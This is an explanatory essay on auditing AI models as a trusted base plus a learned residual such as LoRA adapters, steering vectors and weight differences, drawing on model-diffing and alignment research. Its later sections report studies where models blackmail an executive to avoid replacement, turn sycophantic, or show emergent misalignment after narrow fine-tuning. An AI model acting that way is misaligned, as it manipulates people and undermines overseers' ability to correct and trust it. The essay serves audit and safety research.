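# Auditing AI Behavior as a Trusted Base Plus a Learned Residual

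## What the base and the residual are, and why one would audit them separately

Developers rarely build an AI system from nothing. A company may take a language model it already sells and train it on new data, or a robotics group may add a neural network to adjust a working controller's commands. One can describe the result as the sum of a base, which is the system before the learned change, and a residual, which is whatever the developers added. An auditor, someone who checks a system for behavior that would make it unfit for its purpose, could in principle examine only the residual if people have already examined the base.

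Software reviewers have examined changes separately from existing code for decades. This practice is harder to justify for learned systems, because the residual can be as large as the base and because the two run as a single computation once they are combined.

### Four forms of the residual

The split is easiest to see in robot control. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. (A language model is a policy too: it maps the text so far to probabilities for the next piece of text.) Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, started from an existing policy π₀ and trained a neural network f to add a correction to it, so that in state s the robot takes the action

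a = π₀(s) + f(s).

In one simulated task, a robot arm has to push a block to a target. The hand-written base policy was designed for a block with a friction coefficient of 1.0, and with a coefficient of 0.18 it pushed the block off the table. After a million simulator steps, the residual, f, had learned to compensate, while a policy trained from scratch for the same number of steps never touched the block. The last layer of f starts at zero, so the combined system initially behaves exactly like the base, and any later difference comes from training.

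Roboticists still use the formula. *Residual MPC* (2025) applies it to locomotion, with a base that chooses actions by planning ahead with a model of the robot. But a system can fit an additive formula without having a base to audit. *REFINEPPO* (2026) describes a single learned policy that repeatedly corrects its own proposed action within one decision step. The corrections are added together, but there was no earlier controller for an auditor to examine.

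Language models offer more places to put the residual. Such a model is a stack of layers, and much of the work in each layer consists of multiplying a vector of numbers, the activations, by a matrix of weights. A LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices, giving

W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank, r, is the number of independent directions along which the product BA can act. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, sets B to zero at the start, so here too training begins from the unaltered base. After training, one can add BA to W, which leaves the deployed model no slower than the base, and later subtract it to recover W.

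A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. These are ordinary sizes. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as an example of a matrix dimension and uses rank 8. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 on two of the matrices in each attention layer.

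The adapter can change all 16.8 million weights, because the product BA is also a 4096 by 4096 matrix, in general with a nonzero number in every position. The 0.4% figure therefore does not measure the size of the change in behavior. The rank restricts the pattern of the weight changes to eight directions out of 4096.

A steering vector leaves the weights alone. It is a fixed vector v that someone adds to the activations h at a chosen layer while the model runs, giving

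h + αv,

where the multiplier α sets the strength. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed such vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question and end in different answer letters, one showing the target behavior and the other its opposite. The vector is the average difference in activations at the answer letter. On held-out questions about corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let people modify the model, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. For sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so that adding the vector and subtracting it both lowered the score slightly. The effect also differs from one input to the next, and Braun (2026),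 in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that on some inputs steering does nothing or works backwards. Knowing v exactly is some way short of knowing what v will do.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering, like fine-tuning, is a form of model adaptation, and that it is local and reversible. This matters to an auditor because steering can adapt a model without changing its weights. In an experiment reported in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), researchers extracted a vector from a misaligned model and added it to the activations of an ordinary one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, at every position in the text. The second model's parameters did not change, so its weight file would still have matched the published original.

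Full fine-tuning is further training that may change every weight, and it produces no separate residual. Someone has to compute one afterwards, by subtracting the old weights θ₀ from the new weights θ′:

τ = θ′ − θ₀.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) call τ a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Adding it to θ₀ returns the fine-tuned model, and the subtraction that produces τ makes sense only between models of the same architecture. Their experiments suggest that τ can carry a recognizable trait. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted a scaled copy of τ from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Still, τ contains as many numbers as the model, so the residual for a fully fine-tuned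 GPT-3 has 175 billion numbers.

| Form of residual | Deployed system | Numbers in the residual, for one 4096 × 4096 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Action correction | π₀(s) + f(s) | not applicable; depends on the network f |
| Steering vector | h + αv | 4,096 |
| LoRA adapter, rank 8 | W + BA | 65,536 |
| Weight difference after full fine-tuning | θ₀ + τ | 16,777,216 |

The three language-model forms are closer relatives than they look. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write all of them as changes to one layer. The unaltered layer computes Wh + b, where b is a constant vector, and the altered one computes

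(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

with m₁ and m₂ as strengths. Steering changes b only, and a standard LoRA adapter changes W only. Subtract the unaltered layer and what remains is the residual's direct contribution, m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb. The second term is the same for every input. The first contains h, which the earlier layers of the model have computed. So nobody can work out what an adapter adds to the activations on a given prompt from B and A alone; one has to run the base as well.

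Strength also matters, so an audit of a residual at one strength does not cover the same residual at twice that strength. On Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Xu and colleagues found that a larger multiplier pushed the model further toward the target concept until the effect leveled off. The model's ability to give coherent answers to the task was best near a multiplier of zero and declined as the multiplier moved away from zero.

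### Verified and trusted

Calling something a base means only that it came first. Silver and colleagues' hand-written policies ranged from nearly perfect to so poor that their outputs were little more than hints for the learner. Whether a base deserves confidence is a separate question, and one can have two quite different kinds of confidence in it.

A system is verified if someone has proved that it satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware). According to Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, the seL4 team proved that the kernel's binary code implements its abstract specification and does nothing more. *The Proof* also warns that a proof establishes exactly the property stated, which may differ from the one intended.

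A system is trusted if people accept it for a stated use based on tests or experience, without proof. The large language models that serve as bases are at best trusted. Nobody has specified acceptable behavior for such a model precisely enough to prove that the model meets the specification, and the tests used instead have known gaps. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, says it is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities and behave as they do. It adds that benchmark results alone do not reliably indicate real-world risk.

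Trust of this kind is also specific to a use. If a model has summarized documents for months without incident, that is some evidence about how it will handle the next document, but hardly any evidence about what it would do with access to a company's payment system.

### The argument from software

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes the clearest case for model diffing, which means comparing two models to find what changed between them. It notes that people write the safety tests, so the tests cover only risks that people have already thought of. Searching a whole new model for other risks is like searching a million lines of code for security flaws. When programmers review an update, they instead run a diff tool, a program that lists the differences between two versions of a file, and review the 50 lines that changed.

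The article's second comparison is with an encyclopedia. An editor who receives next year's edition, mostly identical to the trusted current one, uses a change tracker to find and read the new entries. Anthropic recommends the same procedure when a new model is a modified version of a trusted predecessor. (The tool the article then presents, a type of crosscoder, is for the harder case of two models with different architectures.) Anthropic's example of a problem this procedure might have caught before release is the sycophancy that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, which was a change from the previous version.

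Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The base is acceptable for the use at issue.
2. Everything that makes the new system differ from the base lies in the residual.
3. An auditor can read the harm in the residual, or put a bound on it, with less work than auditing the whole system would take.
4. The base's good behavior persists once someone attaches the residual.

If all four claims hold, an auditor who clears the residual has cleared the system. But the claims are of different kinds. Showing that the base is acceptable requires evidence about the intended use. The residual contains every difference by definition, because it is what remains after subtracting the base, so its completeness is no evidence of safety. Subtracting any model's weights from those of an unrelated model with the same architecture would also leave a remainder containing everything that distinguishes them,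 and that remainder would be about as hard to examine as a whole model.

The saving in work therefore has to come from the third premise. A reasonable argument for it is that fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training and aims at a narrower result, so what it changed ought to be simpler than what was there before. An adapter with 0.4% as many numbers as the matrix it modifies at least gives the auditor less to look at. But a full weight difference can contain 175 billion numbers, and Anthropic itself cautions that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction bear on any real risk.

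### Why persistence is a separate premise

The second premise, that every difference lies in the residual, does not imply the fourth, that every new fault lies there as well. The encyclopedia comparison relies on this inference when it describes the added sections as "the only place new errors could have been introduced". That is nearly right for an encyclopedia, because most entries can be read without the others, but the inference fails for a program because its parts call one another.

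On May 13, 2008, the Debian project, which maintains a version of the Linux operating system, disclosed a flaw in its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Tools that check how programs use memory had issued warnings about the library, and Debian had removed the code that caused them (Schneier on Security, *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux*, 2008). According to *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008), the same line of code occurred in two places. In one, it mixed the old contents of an output buffer into the library's random-number generator, and deleting it did almost no harm. In the other, it added all of the generator's randomness, so after it was deleted the generator produced predictable numbers without reporting an error.

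Only the process ID, a number that the operating system assigns to each running program, still varied. According to the Debian Wiki, this left 32,767 possible streams of random numbers for each type of computer architecture, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Programs such as ssh-keygen, which makes the keys people use to log in to remote machines, had not changed, but since September 2006 they had been producing keys that an attacker could guess. Edge points out that the problem also affected machines that had never run the faulty library, because users had copied their weak keys onto them.

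The fault was in the diff, so a reviewer reading the change would have been looking in the right place. But the deleted line looks the same in both places, and a reviewer could see the danger of deleting it only by following the surrounding code to find out what depends on it. The maintainer had raised the two lines on the OpenSSL developers' mailing list beforehand. A reader commenting on Edge's article quotes his message, in which he admits to having no idea what effect the change would have on the generator. A diff shows a reviewer where to start reading, but how much effort it saves depends on how much of the old code they must then read.

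Engineers who work with verified software deal with this by writing down the conditions an addition must meet for the proof to still hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that an ordinary driver, the program that operates a device, cannot break the kernel's security, so it can be added without revisiting the proof. Drivers for devices with direct memory access can break that security, so they must be verified too for the proof to still hold.

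No language model comes with a list of that kind, and there is evidence that base and residual can interact, so that a residual's effect depends on the base it is attached to. Panickssery and colleagues found that adding their refusal vector made Llama 2 7B Chat refuse more often. After they fine-tuned the same model to refuse, adding the vector lowered its refusal score.

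## Choosing the base and establishing how far it can be trusted

An auditor could choose the base from several earlier versions of a chat model, which the company selling it usually keeps. The first is the pretrained model, a network that has learned to continue text from a very large collection. Developers then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which produces an instruction-tuned model, and they or their customers may fine-tune that model again for a particular product. Once the product is on sale, its previous release is also an option.

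### Three candidates for the reference

Call the weights of the pretrained model θ₀, those of the instruction-tuned model θ₁ and those of the deployed model θ₂. If all three have the same architecture, then

θ₂ − θ₀ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₁).

The auditor decides where the base ends and the residual begins, because nothing in the deployed network's weights marks the boundary. An auditor who starts from the pretrained model has to examine everything on the right-hand side, while one who starts from the instruction-tuned model treats the rest as part of the base and examines only the last bracket. The deployed network is the same in both audits.

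The choice of base can change the findings substantially. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias after successive stages of training. Bias was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), 46.2% after direct preference optimization, or DPO (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The residual therefore accounts for 33.7 points of the same final model's bias if the base is the pretrained model, 15.7 if it is the fine-tuned model, and 5.3 if it is the DPO model.

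The pretrained model is the natural reference for anyone who suspects that chat training caused a problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, notes that many worrying behaviors, including sycophancy, arise during fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that pretrained models almost never followed misleading cues in a prompt, such as a suggested answer. Their activations contained only a weak trace of the direction that drives cue-following in chat models, and alignment tuning made that trace three to five times stronger.

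Even a pretrained model may not be a clean starting point. The same paper notes that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. One generation's chat training can therefore leave traces in the next generation's pretrained base.

A company that adds a LoRA adapter to a downloaded instruction-tuned chat model will probably choose that model as the base. This keeps the residual small, but the base then includes every decision the original developer made about refusals and honesty, and the company needs a reason to accept those decisions.

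The previous release is a suitable base when a developer wants to know what users will find different. If the developer pretrained the new release separately, comparing weights won't help, so the auditor has to compare behavior. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that needs only query access to the two models. The auditor collects their answers to a shared set of prompts, then has a language model suggest how they might differ. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* argues that a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences, and instead has an agent write its own. Both methods produce a list of suspected differences. If each release is audited only against the one before it, no single list covers the whole change over several updates.

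### Proof, testing and long use

Whichever base the auditor chooses, somebody has to justify trusting it. A proof is the best justification because it covers every input that meets its assumptions, including inputs nobody thought to test. Besides seL4, engineers have such proofs for some controllers and small neural networks, but not for chat models. A proof about a controller does not cover a network that only imitates that controller.

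Testing gives a statistical bound. Suppose a model fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 10,000 trials, the tester can put the failure rate below about 0.03%, or one in 3,300. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that bound still allows up to 300 failures a day. To support a rate below one in a million, the tester would need three million trials without a failure.

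The assumptions behind this bound are easy to break. If a tester makes 10,000 prompts by filling different names into 100 templates, and the template alone determines whether the model fails, then the test effectively has only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the bound on the true rate doubles.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and a small change to a prompt can be enough to make it inapplicable. In the main experiment of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, 16 models each played an email agent at a fictional company. The agent had instructions to promote American interests, learned that a model with different goals was about to replace it, and found emails showing that the executive responsible was having an affair. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not resort to blackmail under the original prompt, but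 it did so 12% of the time after a small addition. Anthropic gives 100 samples per model for its headline comparison. If none of 100 samples contained blackmail, it would have been sound to conclude that Maverick's rate was below 3% under the original prompt, but badly wrong to apply that bound to the modified one.

Long use avoids the problem of artificial inputs, since users supply real ones, often by the million. But it usually doesn't provide a reliable count of failures. Debian's faulty OpenSSL produced guessable keys for about twenty months without reporting an error. Users of a chat model will complain about a rude answer, but they may never discover that a summary left out an important paragraph. Even a clean record is evidence only about the kind of use that produced it.

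The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a company that has signed it treat a general-purpose AI model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk on three conditions. The model must have gone on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published or have completed the full risk assessment. The company must know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable. An older model can therefore meet the first condition without any test results. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

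A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, if the model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks (apart from minor gains that do not matter to the risk), and if no known difference is likely to raise the risk materially. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra to do for them. This is an audit by comparison, and its result depends heavily on differences the company already knows about. The Code also anticipates that a reference model may lose its status after a company has used it to clear others.

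### Flaws that both models share

Comparing a model with the reference reveals only their differences. If both models have the same flaw to the same degree, the comparison will not reveal it, however serious it is.

The blackmail experiment is a documented case. Anthropic measured a blackmail rate of 87% for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, so an auditor comparing these two releases would have recorded an improvement. Comparing Sonnet 4 with a competitor's model, such as GPT-4.1 or Grok 3 Beta, would hardly have helped, since both had rates of 80%. However, the result depends heavily on which models are compared. Claude Opus went from 51% in version 3 to 96% in version 4, and a comparison that included this scenario would have caught the increase.

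In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the behavior in Claude 4. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behavior, other training might have generalized badly, or a gap in the safety training might have left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses, and the researchers think the model had picked up its expectations about AI from science fiction.

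Their main evidence comes from further training the model, before its chat training, on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large enough set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that what a model learns before chat training affects its later conduct, although the new documents could have suppressed a tendency that came from somewhere else. That is less likely because alignment improved during reinforcement learning even in the run without the extra documents, which would be odd if reinforcement learning had caused the problem.

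Anthropic has since dealt with the measured flaw, and The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has scored zero on the test. But some of these zeros are less trustworthy than others. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on synthetic scenarios resembling the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. An auditor who accepted Sonnet 4.5 as a base because of its score would be applying the rule of three to the kind of input the model had been trained on.

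Milder faults also seem to survive later training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only instruction data. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which may have preserved more of the original model than full fine-tuning would, but the pattern also held for fully fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined the internals of three newer model families and found that post-training (all training after pretraining) left social biases in largely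 the same places and changed their strength only modestly.

The cleanest test varies the base and holds the later training fixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text about AI, then gave all four identical post-training. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. After post-training, and with a system prompt that called for good behavior, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time. The model whose pretraining included about 1% of synthetic documents on well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. An auditor who read only the post-training data would have found no difference between these two models, because that data was identical.

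But a worse base did not always give a worse final model. The model with extra documents about misbehaving AIs had the highest rate before post-training, at 51%, and afterwards did better than the model with ordinary pretraining.

Pretraining can also affect the residual through the reward model, which scores candidate answers. Developers often use one to guide post-training, and they usually build it from a pretrained model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that a reward model built on Gemma gave higher scores to words associated with agency, while one built on Llama gave higher scores to words associated with communion. These differences persisted across many changes to the source and quantity of the preference data. A flaw of this sort would appear in the chat model's residual, but an auditor would have to examine the reward model's base to find the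 cause.

A flaw from pretraining is already present in the earliest candidate base, so choosing an earlier reference does not solve the problem of shared flaws. Auditors have to test the base itself on inputs from the intended use and judge the results against a fixed standard.

### When the base is the less safe part

So far we have treated the residual as the likely source of harm. But when the reference for a chat model is its pretrained version, the residual includes the refusal and honesty training. Removing the residual then leaves a model with no training to refuse anything. The auditor therefore has to ask whether the residual removes enough harm, which is a different question from whether it adds any.

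The base can be the better-behaved part. The model that Tice and colleagues pretrained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action in only 9% of cases before any post-training, and slightly more often afterward. But developers can also deliberately build the reverse arrangement.

Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, call their version the Residual Alignment Model. It freezes a large model, the proposal module, and trains a much smaller language model, the residual aligner, to correct it. If M(y|x) is the probability that the large model gives to answer y for prompt x, and Q(y|x) is the aligner's, the combined system has

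P(y|x) = M(y|x) · Q(y|x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the products so that they sum to one. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, so this is again a base plus a learned correction.

Suppose the large model is choosing its first word in reply to a harmful request and gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the aligner gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.16 for each word, so the combined system picks each one half the time.

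In practice the system works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The large model proposes several candidates from among its most probable tokens, the aligner weighs them, and the system draws one. Training changes only the aligner. The loss is

−E[log Q(desired answers)] + α · E[log Q(the base's own answers)],

so minimizing it makes desired answers more probable under Q and, with a small weight α, the base's usual answers less probable. For preference data, the rejected answer in each pair takes the place of the base's own, and the large model plays no part in the aligner's training.

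Liu and colleagues tested harmlessness on 300 examples. GPT-4 compared each system's answer with the one people preferred in the original dataset. The table gives each system's win rate, corrected for answer length.

| Base | Aligner | Base alone | With aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 1B | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 1B | 73.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, supervised fine-tuning | 3B | 61.0% | 67.9% |
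| Qwen2.5 14B, DPO | 3B | 71.4% | 74.8% |

Every score rose. With 300 examples, each percentage has a sampling error of nearly three points, so the first gain could be chance, though the second and third are less likely to be. All four bases had already been trained on the answers people preferred, by supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The results therefore show that a small aligner can improve a fairly safe base, but not whether it could make an unsafe one acceptable.

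The aligner can choose only among tokens that the large model proposes, which bears on which part to audit. If the large model proposes ten candidates independently and gives the start of a refusal a 2% probability, the refusal will be missing from the list about 82% of the time, and no aligner can select it.

The system also has a fallback, because small aligners can degrade the text. When the aligner has fewer than 7 billion parameters, the system uses it only where the two models' predictions are close. It measures this with the KL divergence from the aligner to the large model, which is the average logarithm of M/Q over tokens drawn from M. If the divergence exceeds 0.1, the system samples from the large model alone. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example the divergence is 0.83, so the system would ignore the aligner and begin with "Sure" 80% of the time. It would ignore even an aligner that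 gave each word a probability of 0.5, because the divergence would be 0.19.

An auditor of this system should start with the large model, even though the aligner takes less effort to examine. The large model supplies all the candidate tokens, and it acts alone where a safety correction would have to be largest. The auditor needs to know how it answers harmful requests unaided and how often its proposals include an acceptable token. The auditor should then test the aligner and count how often the fallback takes over on harmful requests compared with ordinary ones. A developer could avoid the fallback by using an aligner of 7 billion parameters or more, but with an 8-billion-parameter base, the auditor would then have two models of about the same size to examine.

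## Choosing the form and size of the residual

Once an auditor has accepted a base, the developer has to decide what kind of residual to train and how large to make it. Auditors will usually prefer a small one because it leaves them less to examine, but recent experiments show that a residual with fewer parameters does not always change behavior less. In one, training just 26 bytes of parameters gave a model most of the improvement on math problems that full retraining achieves. In another, the smallest adapter produced the most misbehavior.

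### Thirteen trained numbers

An ordinary LoRA adapter cannot shrink below rank 1, which still means about 3 million trained numbers for Llama 3 8B. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below this with a method called TinyLoRA, which builds the change out of the base's own weights. It starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix W, a way of writing W as a sum of simple pieces ordered by how much each contributes. Keeping only the r largest pieces gives three matrices U, Σ and V, and the altered weights are

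W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Each P is a fixed r by r matrix of random numbers, and training adjusts only the coefficients v. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments, so the bracket is a 2 by 2 matrix. Several weight matrices can also share the same coefficients. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 adaptable matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers, and with enough sharing the total falls to 13 trained numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 26 bytes.

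The test was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote four solutions to each problem and earned a reward for each correct final answer. The model scored 76% before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91% with 13 trained numbers and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

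Morris and colleagues explain the gap by what the residual has to store under each training method. Supervised training rewards the model for reproducing a solution token by token, so the update has to store the writer's phrasing as well as the way to solve the problem. Reinforcement learning provides only a score for solutions that the model wrote itself. With a right-or-wrong reward and four samples, one pass over a problem provides at most four bits of information about how to improve.

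The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates the method's benefit. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues used a baseline from earlier published work, in which the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K. This difference suggests that some of the 15-point gain came from getting the model to answer in the expected way. The harder tests in the second set are better evidence. Averaged over six math benchmarks, the untrained model scored 40.3%, the model with 13 trained numbers scored 50.1%, and the fully fine-tuned model, with 7.6 billion, scored 55.2%. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87% of it.

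A method for solving competition problems could not fit into 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base already contains the knowledge and that training changes the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. Two of their other findings fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5% of their best performance, as one would expect if they had more knowledge to draw on. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. These results are all for math and may not carry over to other fields.

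### Reinforcement learning through steering vectors

Steering vectors offer a stricter test of the same idea, because a fixed vector adds the same values to the activations for every input. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every weight and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on the same collection.

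| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The vectors matched full fine-tuning on one model and fell five to seven points short on the other three. On MATH, a harder benchmark, they beat full fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 51.4% to 44.5%. The scoring accepted only answers enclosed in specific formatting, which a purely pretrained model has little reason to produce, so the near-zero scores in the first column don't show an inability to do arithmetic.

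Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills the base model already has. Their argument assumes that a steering vector can amplify existing features but cannot create new ones, which is much of what needs to be shown. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, makes the conclusion more concrete. They trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it closed over half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained model. The vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Putting "To" at the start of the base model's answers raised accuracy by 10 or 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The effect was weaker in Llama.

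A fixed vector can still improve answers that differ completely from one prompt to the next. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay et al., 2026) shows how this works in image generators. Developers had used reinforcement learning to make one generator better at drawing the words a user asks for. Meral and colleagues fitted a set of fixed vectors to imitate the improved model. Adding these vectors to the original model recovered 94% of the improvement, although they contain no information about which words the user wants. Across six image models, the recovery ranged from 90% to 96%. Most of the gain disappeared when the image part of the network read its text information from the unsteered model. The fixed vectors therefore change how the network uses the prompt, which the frozen weights still process.

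In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to imitate language models trained with reinforcement learning. One vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks in math, science, coding and instruction following. The method did much worse, and sometimes collapsed, when the target model had been trained another way. Vectors added near the output also did poorly until the researchers let their strength vary with the input. So a fixed vector suffices when the required correction is similar across inputs, and an adapter or full fine-tuning does better when it isn't.

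Cai and colleagues also found that more than one vector can work. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they trained eight sets of vectors in turn, making each set orthogonal to all earlier ones, so that it shared no direction with them. The first set scored 67.5% on a science benchmark and the eighth scored 62.0%. (In a similar check on a math model, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues found that orthogonal replacements did not match the original.) An auditor who has learned to recognize one vector for a behavior may therefore not recognize another vector for the same behavior.

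### What the number of parameters measures

The size of a residual limits how much information training can have stored in it, which is useful to an auditor. For example, thirteen two-byte numbers hold 208 bits, too few for a long document or a substantial body of knowledge that the base lacked.

A small residual can still change behavior a great deal. If the base can already behave in two quite different ways, one bit is enough to choose between them. In the math experiments, the few trained parameters appear to have selected abilities that the base gained in pretraining. By the same argument, a tiny residual could in principle select deception or hostility, provided the base has learned what these look like, as any model trained on a large part of the internet has. How much harm a small residual can do therefore depends largely on what the base is capable of, which an auditor cannot learn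 by counting the residual's parameters.

The effect of trained vectors also depends on the base they are attached to, as it did with Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues moved trained vectors between related models. Vectors from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from the math version made the instruction-tuned version perform worse than it did with no vectors.

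### Broad misbehavior from rank-1 adapters

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of a small residual selecting something unwanted. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned language models on 6,000 answers to ordinary coding requests. The code contained security holes that the answers didn't mention. Afterwards the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, ranging from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this happened in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses and 4.7% of those from the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

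A small residual can cause emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it more reliably with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts, it appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause it. Steering vectors can have the same side effect, as that paper's title indicates. Turner and Soligo's group then studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with nine rank-1 adapters, a residual small enough to analyze in detail. They extracted a direction in the activations that accompanied the misbehavior. Adding it to the original model caused misaligned answers, and removing it from the fine-tuned model, or from two others trained on different data, reduced them.

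Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice tends to make it harmful in general, not only when it gives medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the general solution having a lower loss on the training data and being more stable than the narrow one. Training works by reducing the loss, so it tends to find the general solution unless something pushes it away.

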